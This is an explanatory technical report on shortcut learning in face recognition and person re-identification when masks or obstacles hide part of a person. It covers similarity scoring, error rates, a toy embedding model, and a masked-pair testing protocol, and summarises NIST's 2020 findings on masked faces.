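# Shortcut reliance in face and person recognition when part of the person is hidden

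## How recognition models compare people, and which cues count as shortcuts

Face recognition and person re-identification are computer vision tasks that decide whether different images show the same person. Face recognition uses the face alone, often at close range and with the person's cooperation, as at a border gate. Person re-identification, or re-ID, uses mostly the whole body, in footage from cameras that may be too far away to resolve a face. Both depend on features that differ between people and stay with a person from one image to the next. When masks, sunglasses, parked cars, other pedestrians or the edge of the frame hide some of those features, a model's output may then depend on other things in the image, such as the mask itself, a jacket, the wall behind the person or the colour cast of a particular camera. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Whether a given feature is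 a shortcut depends partly on how the system compares images and partly on what its operator needs from the comparison.

### From image to decision

A face recognition system first finds the face, brings it into a standard position and crops it. In *The Good, the Better, and the Best*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) crop every face to 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network then turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) in which images of one person should lie close together. Re-ID systems do the same with a box around the body.

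Training gives the embedding this property. The network of Dias and colleagues learns from about 252,000 labelled face images and keeps one reference direction, a prototype, for each person in the collection. For every training image, a loss function measures how well the embedding lines up with that person's prototype and with everyone else's, and training adjusts the network to improve the match with the right one. Their loss function, CosFace, subtracts 0.35 from the score against the right prototype, so an image that scores 0.70 counts as scoring only 0.35, and the right prototype's score has to be well above the others. The procedure doesn't specify which pixels the embedding should depend on, so any feature that separates the people in the training collection lowers the loss.

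To compare two new images, the system computes a similarity score from their embeddings, usually the cosine of the angle between them. To calculate the cosine, it multiplies the two embeddings number by number, adds up the products and divides the total by both embeddings' lengths (an embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). The cosine lies between −1 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold the operator has set in advance, the system declares a match.

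Suppose an embedding had only three numbers. Anna's enrolment photograph gives (2, 2, 1) and a second photograph of her gives (2, 1, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 8. Each vector has a magnitude of 3, so this genuine pair scores 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89. A photograph of Beth gives (−1, 2, 2), which forms an impostor pair with Anna's enrolment photograph and scores 4/9, or 0.44. A threshold of 0.6 classifies both pairs correctly. At 0.9 the system would reject Anna's second photograph, and at 0.4 it would accept Beth as Anna.

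Two rates measure how often a system makes these mistakes at a given threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that it wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that it wrongly rejects. If 10 of 10,000 impostor pairs reach the threshold, the FMR is 0.1%; if 20 of 1,000 genuine pairs fall short of it, the FNMR is 2%. Raising the threshold can lower the FMR and raise the FNMR, but never the reverse.

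Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* names these two rates as the key metrics in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests of face recognition algorithms. Rankings often report only one of them. For example, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that one algorithm had the fourth-lowest FNMR on mugshots and the fifth-lowest on border images. Rankings by FNMR are meaningful only if every algorithm ran at a comparable FMR, because a system that accepts everybody has an FNMR of zero.

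### Verification, identification and re-identification

Face verification (1:1) compares one image with one claimed identity, for example to check whether a traveller is the person in the passport. Face identification (1:N) compares one image with a collection of enrolled people to find which of them it shows, if any. The chance of a false match grows with the size of the collection. With a false match rate (FMR) of 0.001% and 100,000 enrolled people, a search for someone who isn't enrolled produces one false match on average, and if the comparisons were independent, about 63% of such searches would produce at least one. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) therefore uses separate error rates for identification. The false positive identification rate depends on the number of people enrolled and the threshold, and the false negative identification rate also depends on how many candidates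 from the list somebody examines.

Person re-ID, as *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) defines it, matches images of the same person across cameras whose views do not overlap. The image that the operator searches with is the query, and the collection searched is the gallery. The system sorts the gallery by similarity to the query, and evaluators usually score the order of the list with no threshold at all. The rank-1 score is the share of queries for which the top result is correct. Mean average precision (mAP) takes in every correct image. Peng, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning-based Occluded Person Re-identification*, give the formula for a single query with M correct images in the gallery:

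average precision = (1/M) × (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + M/r_M)

Here r₁ is the position of the first correct image in the list, r₂ is the position of the second, and so on. The mAP is the mean of this value over all queries.

Two queries with three correct images each can have similar average precision but different rank-1 results. If the correct images for the first query are at positions 1, 4 and 6, its average precision is (1 + 2/4 + 3/6)/3, or 0.67. If those for the second are at positions 2, 3 and 4, its average precision is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3, or 0.64. Only the first query succeeds at rank 1, so the rank-1 score over the pair is 50%, while the mAP is 65%. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Occluded Person Re-Identification with Deep Learning*, call the two measures complementary because the rank-based score ignores correct images further down the list. Neither measure covers cases where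 the person is absent from the gallery. The average precision formula divides by the number of correct images, so it assumes that there is at least one.

### Occluded and partial images

An image can show only part of a person because it is occluded or because it is partial. In an occluded image, something visible in front of the person, called the occluder, hides part of them. In a partial image, the rest of the person lies outside the frame or the crop. For example, a photo of a face behind a surgical mask is occluded, while a crop of the same face from the eyebrows to the bridge of the nose is partial.

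Re-ID researchers often make partial images from occluded ones. Peng and colleagues describe the test set Partial-REID as containing 60 people, with five full-body and five partial images each. Its makers produced the partial images by cutting out the obstacle by hand. Occluded-REID contains 200 people, with five full-body images each and five in which the obstacle is still visible. Peng and colleagues use "occluded re-ID" for both partial and occluded images unless they specify otherwise, so readers should check which kind a reported score is based on.

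Partial and occluded images both lack information about the person, but they cause different problems. An occluded image also contains pixels from the occluder, which the network encodes in the embedding along with everything else. Partial images tend to be misaligned because the system stretches every box to the same input size. If the box contains only a head and chest, the chest may end up where the legs would be in a full-body image, and at a larger scale. Occluded images can also be misaligned when the detector draws its box around the visible part of the body.

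### What makes a cue a shortcut

The general idea of a shortcut comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify by location. A person would have classified by shape, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that nothing in the training pictures indicated which rule the network's makers intended.

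They therefore define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) placed a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels in each training image, at a position that depended on the image's class, and tested the trained networks on images with and without the patch. Accuracy was nearly perfect with the patch and much worse without it, and they use this gap to measure how much a network relies on the shortcut.

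*A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) defines a shortcut as a feature whose correlation with the answer is not causal, which makes it unreliable once the process that generates the data changes. Its example is a watermark on chest X-rays, which may predict a diagnosis in one setting but has no part in the disease. The definition works less well for recognizing people, because who someone is influences what they wear, how they cut their hair and which corridors they walk down. Clothing therefore has a causal link to identity, but it is still of little use for recognizing someone a month later.

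Another account, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), emphasizes ease of learning. It separates a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). Shortcut bias is the network's reliance on the more available feature minus a statistically optimal classifier's reliance on it. A cue that carries real information deserves some weight, so only the excess counts as bias. This account explains why networks learn shortcuts, but it is harder to apply to a trained face matcher because nobody knows the optimal reliance on, say, eyebrows.

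Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that the rival definitions share the idea that a shortcut is easy to learn but incorrect. Their own definition compares pairs of inputs that agree on one feature and differ on another, which is close to how recognition systems work. But it is very broad. They prove that if a fully correct feature exists, any model whose accuracy is strictly between zero and one has some shortcut relative to it, so the definition does not help much in choosing between two such models.

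From here on, this report uses the definition based on shift and ties the shift to the system's purpose. A shortcut cue is a feature that predicts identity in the training or test data but does not establish it in use. An identity cue is a feature that distinguishes the person and persists under the conditions in which the system will be used. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal version for a different application, splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part adds information about the answer beyond what the core part supplies, but in deployment it adds none. Cues used to recognize people seldom fit this split exactly. Hair, for example, still carries some information after a week, so the question is usually how much information a cue has lost.

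In the example of Anna and Beth, adding a fourth number that responds to a red jacket makes the embedding less reliable. Anna wore a red jacket at enrolment, so her list is now (2, 2, 1, 4). She isn't wearing it in her second photograph, which gives (2, 1, 2, 0), but Beth is wearing a similar one in hers, which gives (−1, 2, 2, 4). Compared with Anna's enrolment photograph, Anna's score drops from 0.89 to 0.53 and Beth's rises from 0.44 to 0.80. With the threshold still at 0.6, the model rejects Anna and accepts Beth as Anna. If Anna had worn the jacket both times, her score would have risen to 0.96, so the fourth number would have looked like an improvement in a test that used only photographs from the same afternoon. *Identity-aware Feature Decoupling Learning for Clothing-change Person Re-identification* (2025) shows the same error in a real baseline model, which rates a different person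 as the closer match because of the texture of the clothing.

### Sorting cues by use

Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with bird photographs. Water in the background is a spurious feature if the model should recognise waterbirds by their anatomy, but it is the relevant feature if the model should classify them by habitat. In person recognition, whether a cue is a shortcut depends largely on the time between images. Clothing is a reasonable cue for following someone through a building for ten minutes, but a shortcut for finding them a month later.

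In most cases, whoever runs the system can decide whether a feature is a shortcut by asking whether it will still be there in the next image, how many other people in the gallery share it, and whether it moves with the person or belongs to the place and the equipment. At a gate, where somebody may be trying to pass as somebody else, how easily an impostor could copy the feature also matters. The answers depend on the site. In a hospital where all the nurses wear the same uniform, for example, clothing is a poor cue for telling them apart.

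The table applies these questions to nine cues under ordinary conditions, where people wear their own clothes rather than uniforms. "Weak" means that a cue carries some information about the person but cannot support a match alone.

| Cue | Same-hour tracking in one building | Search across days | Identity check at a gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occluder | Shortcut if part of the scene (pillar, car); weak if worn (mask) | Shortcut | Shortcut |
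| Clothing | Identity cue | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Hair | Identity cue | Weak: hats and haircuts intervene | Shortcut: the document photo may be years old, and hair is easy to copy |
| Glasses | Weak: many people own similar frames | Weak: people take them off or own several pairs | Shortcut: anyone can put on a pair |
| Background | Shortcut: stays behind when the person moves on | Shortcut | Shortcut |
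| Camera | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Viewpoint | Shortcut: a back view resembles other back views | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Body shape | Weak: shared by many, and coats and bags alter it | Weak, but survives a change of clothes | Little use: the image shows mainly the face |
| Face | Identity cue where the image resolves it | Identity cue where the image resolves it | Identity cue, and the basis of the check |

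Background, camera and viewpoint are shortcuts in all three columns because they describe the recording. They can still predict identity very well in a badly collected dataset, for example one in which each person passed only one or two cameras. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such correlations sampling-induced and distinguishes them from world-induced correlations, which also exist outside the dataset, such as a person's habit of wearing the same coat all winter. Better data collection can remove the link between person and camera, but any representative sample of winter footage will still link the person to the coat. Background shortcuts also affect animal recognition. Earlier work on wildlife cameras found that classifiers had memorised the scenery so thoroughly that they lost accuracy at new sites, and *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*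 (2026) extends this finding to the re-identification of individual jaguars.

### Why the most conspicuous feature may identify nobody

*Thinking Before Matching* (2026) describes clothing colour as a dominant but changeable cue. How dominant a cue is depends a good deal on its area. Hermann and colleagues generated images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, and set how reliably each indicated the right class. When both were right 90% of the time, ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the circle as the circle grew. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied more on the circle even when it was the less reliable cue. The images were artificial, so applying this result to clothing is an inference, but clothing covers most of the person in a full-body image, while the face may take up a few dozen pixels.

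A feature's size and contrast determine how easily a network can extract it, but not how many people share it. Dias and colleagues tested how well hair distinguishes people by training simple classifiers on eight yes-or-no labels per photograph, such as bald, bangs, black hair and grey hair, without using the images themselves. Given an equal mix of genuine and impostor pairs, the classifiers were right 79.81% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When the task was to name the person, they were right 1.65% of the time, against 0.02% for guessing.

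Both results can come from the same labels. Suppose half the population has a trait that never changes within a person. A system that declares a match whenever two images agree on the trait accepts every genuine pair and rejects half of the impostor pairs. It scores 75% on a balanced test, with an FNMR of zero and an FMR of 50%. In a gallery of 5,000 people, it narrows the search to 2,500. If half the passengers on a train are wearing masks, a mask is an even worse cue, because people can take it off and because two strangers may score as more alike when both wear one.

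Dias and colleagues suspect that hair did so well because each person's hair varies little between photographs in common face datasets. If so, the 79.81% partly reflects how those datasets were collected, and hair should be less useful at a gate that compares travellers with ten-year-old passport photographs.

Shortcuts can also be hard to see. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* tested two artificial shortcuts, a short red or blue line in the corner of the image and a faint pattern of noise across the whole image. The line represented cues such as a marker on a radiograph, and the noise represented subtle distortions from a camera lens. A network can learn to rely on the noise even though people can hardly see it. Someone checking re-ID footage for suspicious cues will therefore probably miss a subtle lens distortion, even though they will notice a red jacket.

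## Why hiding part of a person makes shortcuts stronger

An obstacle hides some of the evidence about a person, which Peng and colleagues call missing information, and adds pixels of its own, which they call noisy information. The similarity score cannot be used to detect either, because the cosine depends only on an embedding's direction and not on its length. When half the evidence from a face is gone, whatever else the embedding contains makes up a larger share of it.

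### What training leaves in the embedding

Training rewards any feature that separates people, so an embedding contains more than identity even when nothing is hidden. Dias and colleagues ran their label-only test on accessories as well as hair. A classifier given only labels for hats and earrings was right about 75.07% of balanced pairs, almost matching the 75.55% achieved with labels for nose shape. They also trained face networks with a penalty for encoding a chosen group of labels in the embedding. Penalising accessories raised average accuracy from 84.66% to 84.74%, while penalising hair lowered it to 84.04%. Dias and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the network relied on hair, which may have inflated its benchmark scores. But both changes are under one percentage point, so it is hard to tell from them how heavily the network relied on hair.

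How reliably a cue predicts the right answer also matters. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed a standard collection of labelled photographs at 22 JPEG settings. They tied each category of object to one setting, with a probability that they varied from 0 to 100%. As the link grew stronger, the trained networks became more sensitive to compression and less accurate on ordinary test images, but more accurate on test images with the same link. These were general image classifiers, so applying the result to person recognition is an inference, but a dataset that ties each person to one jacket or one camera has the same structure.

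Networks also pick up some features more readily than others. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained two standard networks on generated images of coloured, textured shapes. Before training, a simple classifier could read colour from a network's upper layers more accurately than shape, and shape more accurately than texture. When two features predicted the right answer equally well, the trained networks represented the feature that had been easier to read before training far more strongly than the other. When colour and shape both predicted the answer perfectly, some layers held less information about shape after training than before. In a separate test on strings of ones and zeros, an easy but less reliable feature could suppress a harder one that was right 90% of the time.

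Hermann and colleagues found that this bias depends on the type of network. Linear models came close to the statistically optimal balance between an easy feature and a more reliable one. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to bias a model towards the easy feature, and the bias was stronger in deeper networks. Face matchers and re-ID models are deep, nonlinear networks.

An obstacle, such as a blue mask, may leave a trace in the embedding even if it never helped to lower the loss in training. Hermann and Lampinen found that training only partly suppresses features that have nothing to do with the task, so a classifier could still read them from the trained network at better than chance. The usual training data do little to correct this. In Occluded-DukeMTMC, a common re-ID dataset, Peng and colleagues found obstacles in 9% of the training images and 100% of the queries, which is one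 reason developers add covered images to training.

### A toy model of a covered face

The model below is an illustration and doesn't describe any real network. Each person has an identity direction *i* and each type of obstacle has an occluder direction *o*. All of these have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. An image with an obstacle in it has the embedding

(1 − a)·i + a·o

scaled back to length 1. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the obstacle gets. Before scaling, the embedding's length is √((1 − a)² + a²).

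If two strangers wear the same kind of mask, their identity directions contribute nothing to the score, because they are at right angles. Only the masks overlap, and the score is

a² / ((1 − a)² + a²)

If one person appears once with the mask and once without it, only the identity parts overlap, and the score is

(1 − a) / √((1 − a)² + a²)

| a | Two strangers, same occluder | Same person, one image covered | Same person, two different occluders |
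| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

Suppose the threshold is 0.4. Two masked strangers reach it when a/(1 − a) equals √(0.4/0.6), or 0.816, so a is about 0.45. Above that, the system accepts any two people in the same mask as one person. It also accepts genuine pairs with one covered image until a is about 0.70, so an operator who tests only those pairs would miss the false matches between 0.45 and 0.70. In a re-ID ranking, a stranger behind the same obstacle ranks above the person's own unobstructed photograph once a exceeds about 0.56.

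The assumption that strangers score zero is realistic on average. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) reports distances between photographs in a standard face collection. For one version of ArcFace, a widely used face matcher, different people were 0.996 apart on average, on a scale where 1 is a right angle, which gives a similarity of about 0.004. Photographs of the same person were 0.290 apart, so an ordinary genuine pair scores about 0.71 rather than the 1 assumed in the model. Covering one image at a = 0.5 then lowers the genuine pair's score to 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.50, the same as the score of two strangers in the same mask.

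The assumption that each obstacle has a single direction, whoever's face it covers, is harder to defend. In *Occlusion Robust Face Recognition Based on Mask Learning*, Song, Gong and colleagues (2019) compared a network's responses to different people behind the same obstacle. The obstacle disturbed much the same elements for each person in the last convolutional layer, which still retains the image's spatial layout, but in the top, fully connected layer, the disturbed elements depended heavily on whose face it was. If the occluder parts of two strangers' embeddings have a cosine of 0.5, their score at a = 0.5 falls from 0.50 to 0.25, and the score doesn't reach the threshold until a is about 0.67.

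Above all, the model leaves out the identity information that the obstacle hides. It shrinks the identity part of the embedding but keeps its direction intact, so two photographs of one person in the same mask would score a perfect 1. *Masked Face Recognition* (2021) found nothing of the kind when it tested four automatic systems and a group of human experts. Masks pushed genuine scores towards the impostor range, and in most cases they pushed slightly further when both faces wore one. Impostor scores moved less than genuine scores, though more with two masks than with one, as the toy model would predict. (NIST has measured the resulting error rates on a far larger scale.)

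Software can't restore the hidden part of the face either. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (2026) used ArcFace to compare original faces with versions in which an AI tool had removed a mask, and concluded that those versions aren't suitable for identifying people. The tool can generate a plausible mouth and chin, but the masked photo doesn't show what the real ones look like.

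A small change brings some of this loss into the model. Suppose that the parts of two strangers' faces that remain visible have a similarity of s, where the original model had zero. Their score behind the same mask becomes

((1 − a)²·s + a²) / ((1 − a)² + a²)

With s = 0.3, the pair already scores 0.41 at a = 0.3, where the original model gave 0.16.

### Four ways the match goes wrong

**The network encodes the obstacle as if it were part of the person.** The toy model describes this case, and face embeddings do hold information about what people wear. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on the embeddings of some celebrities and tested it on others. It detected eyeglasses with a balanced accuracy of 97.3% from the embeddings of FaceNet, another well-known face matcher, and 90.6% from ArcFace embeddings. For hats, the figures were 95.4% and 92.8%.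 It was much less accurate on some features of the face itself, such as a big nose (77.4% and 75.8%).

A classifier's ability to detect glasses in an embedding doesn't prove that glasses affect the score. Leroy and colleagues tested for an effect more directly by taking one photograph per person and comparing distances between strangers who shared an attribute with distances between strangers who didn't. The comparison covered 40 attributes, including eyeglasses. For a large majority, the two sets of distances differed by more than chance would explain, but no attribute came close to forming its own cluster. The effect in ordinary photographs is therefore real but modest, though a mask over half the face may well have a larger one.

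**The model depends on one region and fails when something covers it.** This isn't a shortcut in itself, because the region may be a good identity cue. But Hermann and Lampinen's results suggest that if the eyes and the mouth both identify the training faces, a network may learn mostly one of them, and then it has little else to use when that one is covered. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi, 2025) used nine face models to look for the most influential pixels in images of 1,000 people. Covering the top 1% of pixels lowered the similarity score by 0.115, about four times as much as covering random pixels (0.029).

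Their results also suggest that face models seldom depend on a single spot. The nose made up 18.9% to 29.7% of the critical area, depending on the model, and the rest was spread over other parts of the image. A genuine pair that starts at 0.71 would still score about 0.60 after losing its most influential 1%. A surgical mask covers far more than that, including much of the nose.

**Cues outside the hidden region account for more of the score.** This can happen even if the network's response to those cues stays the same. In Anna's enrolment embedding from the earlier example, (2, 2, 1, 4), the last number responds to her red jacket and accounts for 16 of the 25 units of squared length, or 64%. If a parked car hides part of Anna but not the jacket, and this halves the three identity numbers, the embedding becomes (1, 1, 0.5, 4) and the jacket's share rises to 88%. Anna's score against her own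 photograph without the jacket drops from 0.53 to 0.31, while her score against Beth, who is wearing a similar jacket, rises from 0.80 to 0.84.

It is less clear how far this applies to face matchers. *Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts* (2025) reports that FaceNet and ArcFace scores change little when hairstyle, hair colour or headwear changes, and suggests this is because both models work from tight crops of the face. Terhörst and colleagues, however, found that a classifier can detect hats in the same two kinds of embedding. These findings can both be true if a hat is easy to detect in the embedding but has little effect on the cosine similarity. Tight crops also leave out most clothing and background, so the problem should be worse in re-ID than in face matching.

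**The network encodes another pedestrian in place of the target.** In a crowd, the box around one person often contains part of someone else. In *Feature Erasing and Diffusion Network for Occluded Person Re-Identification*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that a second pedestrian is more likely to cause a mismatch than an object is, because a real person's features contaminate the embedding. They also show that the tools many re-identification methods use to locate body parts, and so separate the person from the obstacle, work on people behind objects but fail on crops containing several people.

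The toy model gives the same ordering. A pillar can cause false matches only with other images that contain a pillar. If the occluder direction is another person's identity direction, the image scores a/√((1 − a)² + a²) against every clear photograph of that person. This score reaches the threshold of 0.4 at a = 0.30, whereas two strangers behind the same object need a = 0.45. At a = 0.5, the image scores 0.71 against both pedestrians. The features involved may all be valid identity cues, so training a network to ignore clothing or background wouldn't solve this. The network also has to determine which of the two people the box is meant to show.

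### Telling a shortcut from missing information

Shortcut reliance and missing information both lower accuracy, and a raised impostor score doesn't show which is responsible. In the toy model, two strangers score 0.4 if the obstacle has a weight of 0.45 and the visible parts of their faces have nothing in common. They also score 0.4 if the obstacle has no weight and the visible parts have a similarity of 0.4.

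*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) applied artificial masks to 1,000 pairs of different people and found that covering the eyes and nose raised their similarity much more than covering the mouth or cheek. The eyes and nose may be the regions that best distinguish people, or the network may be matching one mask with the other. The experiment can't separate these explanations because both faces in a pair lost the same region and gained the same mask.

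The system's wrong matches distinguish missing information from reliance on a shortcut. If information is missing, the wrong match should be somebody whose visible features resemble the target's, whatever is covering the rest. If the system relies on a shortcut, the wrong match should tend to be somebody who shares the cue. Suppose 10% of the people in a gallery are wearing red jackets, and wearing one is unrelated to the rest of a person's appearance. If missing information is the only problem, about 10% of the wrong top results for queries in red jackets should also show red jackets. If 60% of them do, the jacket is very probably affecting the ranking.

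Counts like these need care, because people who share a cue may also look alike. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) sorted impostor pairs by the gender a commercial classifier assigned to each photograph. Pairs with matching labels had higher ArcFace scores than pairs with different labels. A shared label therefore helps predict which strangers a face matcher will confuse, but it doesn't show that the matcher relies on a shortcut, since the faces may have similar features.

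A stronger test changes the cue without changing the visible part of the person. Stojnić and colleagues do this for image processing. In one condition, the test image and the correct candidates share a JPEG setting, while the wrong candidates have a different one. In the other, the test image shares its setting with the wrong candidates. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions measures how much the processing interferes with recognition. In another version of the test, the wrong candidates come from either the same type of camera as the test image or a different type.

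The same design works for masks. The tester covers the same area of every query and gallery face, so the amount of visible face stays the same. In the first run, the query and the correct gallery image have blue masks and the other gallery images have black ones. In the second, the query's mask is still blue, but the correct image has a black mask and the others have blue ones. The system should do equally well in both runs if missing information is the only problem, and worse in the second if it encodes the mask. In the toy model at a = 0.5, the correct image scores 1 and every stranger scores 0 in the first run, while in the second they all score 0.50. Both masks must have the same outline and be equally opaque, or the runs will differ in how much of the face they show. A plain grey patch in place of one mask isn't a neutral baseline, because the network may encode the patch as well.

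A system can have both problems, and the same two runs help to measure each. The difference in accuracy between the runs comes from the mask's appearance. If accuracy is still lower when every mask in the test is different, matching masks can't be the cause of that remaining loss. Most of it probably comes from missing information, although very poor face images can also score as similar when they have no object in common.

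## Testing face matchers with every combination of covered and uncovered images

A mask can appear in neither image of a pair, in one or in both, and the errors differ in each case. At a passport gate, the stored photograph shows an uncovered face, but the traveller may be wearing a mask. Both images are covered if someone wears a mask when enrolling on a phone or at an airport check-in desk and keeps it on. Most published tests include pairs with one masked image but leave out pairs with two. When NIST tested both, most algorithms made slightly fewer false matches than usual with one masked image and many more with two.

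### Running the test

The tester needs at least two uncovered photographs of each person, preferably from different days, and a covered version of each photograph. Every condition should use the same photographs, so that only the covering changes.

The threshold comes first, and it comes from uncovered pairs alone. With 500 people and one comparison for every two of them, there are 124,750 impostor pairs. For an FMR of 0.1%, the tester sorts their scores from highest to lowest and places the threshold at about the 125th. It then stays there for all the other conditions, because most operators run a system with a single threshold. If the tester chose a new threshold for the masked pairs, so that their FMR was 0.1% as well, the extra false matches would vanish from the results. (An operator may later decide to use a separate threshold for masked faces, but first has to know how large the problem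 is.)

| Condition | Enrolled image | New image | What to look for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither covered | No mask | No mask | The baseline for both error rates |
| One covered | No mask | Blue mask | FNMR rises if the mask hides features the model needs or adds something to the embedding |
| Both covered, same occluder | Blue mask | Blue mask | FMR rises if masks push up the scores of strangers |
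| Both covered, different occluders | Black mask | Blue mask | If FMR is lower here than with matching masks, the look of the mask is adding to the score |

Genuine pairs should also be split into those with matching masks and those with different masks. Someone who wears the same patterned mask in both images may match partly because of the mask, which lowers the FNMR even though the matcher is no better at recognising the face. If people might also enrol in a mask and take it off later, the tester should run that version of the one-covered condition too. Swapping the two images doesn't change the cosine, but the enrolled image is often a good portrait and the new one a hurried webcam frame, so a mask on one may impair matching more than a mask on the other.

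For each condition, the tester records the false match rate (FMR), the false non-match rate (FNMR) and the share of images for which the software produces no embedding. NIST gives any comparison involving a failed image a low similarity score, so failures raise the FNMR and lower the FMR. If the software fails at random on half of all masked images, three-quarters of the impostor pairs in which both images are masked can't produce a false match, and the FMR understates the risk of a false match for people whose images the software can process.

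The number of pairs limits how low an FMR the test can measure. By the "rule of three", a test with no errors in N independent trials is still compatible with a true error rate of about 3/N. Supporting an FMR of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes at least 300,000 independent impostor pairs, and more in practice, because pairs that share photographs are not independent. A small organisation will usually need to set its threshold at an FMR of 0.1% or 1%, and results from a few dozen people are rough.

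### What NIST found in 2020

NIST (2020) published its first study of masks, IR 8311, in July of that year. It tested 89 pre-pandemic algorithms on pairs of images in which only the new image showed a mask. False matches stayed level or fell modestly, and NIST concluded in its announcement that masks did not undermine this aspect of security. That conclusion was fair for the pairs tested, but it did not hold for pairs with masks in both images, which NIST added four months later.

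The second study, IR 8331, remains the main source on the question. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) report on 152 algorithms, 65 of them submitted since mid-March 2020. The 6.2 million photographs came from US government use. The enrolled images were about 1 million portraits from applications for immigration benefits, and the other 5.2 million images were webcam pictures of travellers at the border. These gave 3.2 million genuine and 200 million impostor comparisons. The threshold for each algorithm was the score at which 1 in 100,000 unmasked impostor pairs matched, which gives about 2,000 false matches.

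All the masks were digital. Software located the main points of each face and drew a solid shape over the lower part. Ngan and colleagues varied the shape's outline (round, or as wide as the face), its colour and how far up the nose it reached. The algorithms received the masked images and had to find the faces themselves.

Without masks, the most accurate algorithms rejected about 0.3% of genuine pairs. When the new image had the highest-coverage mask, which hid around 70% of the face, the lowest rejection rate was about 5%. Many algorithms did much worse, and some that rejected fewer than 1% of unmasked genuine pairs rejected 10% to 40% of masked ones. The table gives the FNMR of five algorithms with wide masks on the new image only. "Low" means the mask stops below the nose, "medium" is the usual position and "high" reaches nearly to the eyes.

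| Algorithm | No mask | Light blue, low | Light blue, medium | Light blue, high | Black, medium | Red, medium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| deepglint-002 | 0.39% | 0.77% | 2.37% | 4.55% | 2.54% | 2.34% |
| dahua-005 | 0.34% | 1.55% | 6.60% | 11.35% | 6.01% | 5.79% |
| idemia-006 | 0.48% | 3.27% | 5.39% | 9.11% | 7.14% | 6.07% |
| pensees-001 | 1.06% | 3.09% | 4.61% | 9.21% | 5.79% | 13.38% |
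| cyberlink-005 | 0.55% | 3.76% | 13.74% | 18.08% | 16.10% | 42.85% |

Mask coverage affected nearly every algorithm. For the median algorithm in the newer group, low, medium and high masks multiplied the false non-match rate (FNMR) by about 6, 20 and 30. Operators can therefore avoid most of the extra rejections by asking people to pull the mask below the nose for a moment, and NIST included the low position with that in mind. Wide masks caused about one and a half times as many false non-matches as round ones.

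Mask colour is more useful for studying shortcuts, because a red mask hides exactly as much of the face as a light blue one. Many algorithms made more errors with red and black masks than with light blue and white ones, but Ngan and colleagues did not establish why. The table shows that the effect varied between algorithms. Dahua-005 did slightly better with red masks than with light blue ones, while cyberlink-005 had three times the FNMR with red masks. Failures to produce an embedding explain only a little of that increase. In a sample of 10,000 images per mask type, cyberlink-005 produced no embedding for 7.2% of faces in red masks and 2.9% of faces in light blue ones, a difference of about 4 percentage points, while its FNMR rose by 29 points. The rest of the increase came from low similarity scores. Either the software misplaced the face before encoding it, or the colour itself changed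 the embedding.

The false match rate (FMR) depended on how many of the images showed masks. When only the new image did, most algorithms had a slightly lower FMR than without masks, usually by less than a factor of two. When both images did, most had an FMR 10 to 100 times higher at the same threshold. A system set to accept 1 impostor in 100,000 would then accept between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Many algorithms also rejected fewer genuine pairs when both images showed masks than when only one did, so an operator who tracked only complaints from rejected users would have thought that enrolling people in masks was an improvement. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* gives the example of a phone, which a stranger could unlock far more easily if the owner's stored image showed a mask.

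Two algorithms, idemia-006 and pensees-001, kept their false match rate (FMR) roughly constant whichever images had masks. A third, deepglint-002, had the lowest false non-match rate (FNMR) on masked faces. With a medium light blue mask, it rejected about half as many genuine pairs as the other two did. A buyer who chose by FNMR on masked faces alone would therefore not have picked either of the two algorithms that were best protected against false matches between masked strangers.

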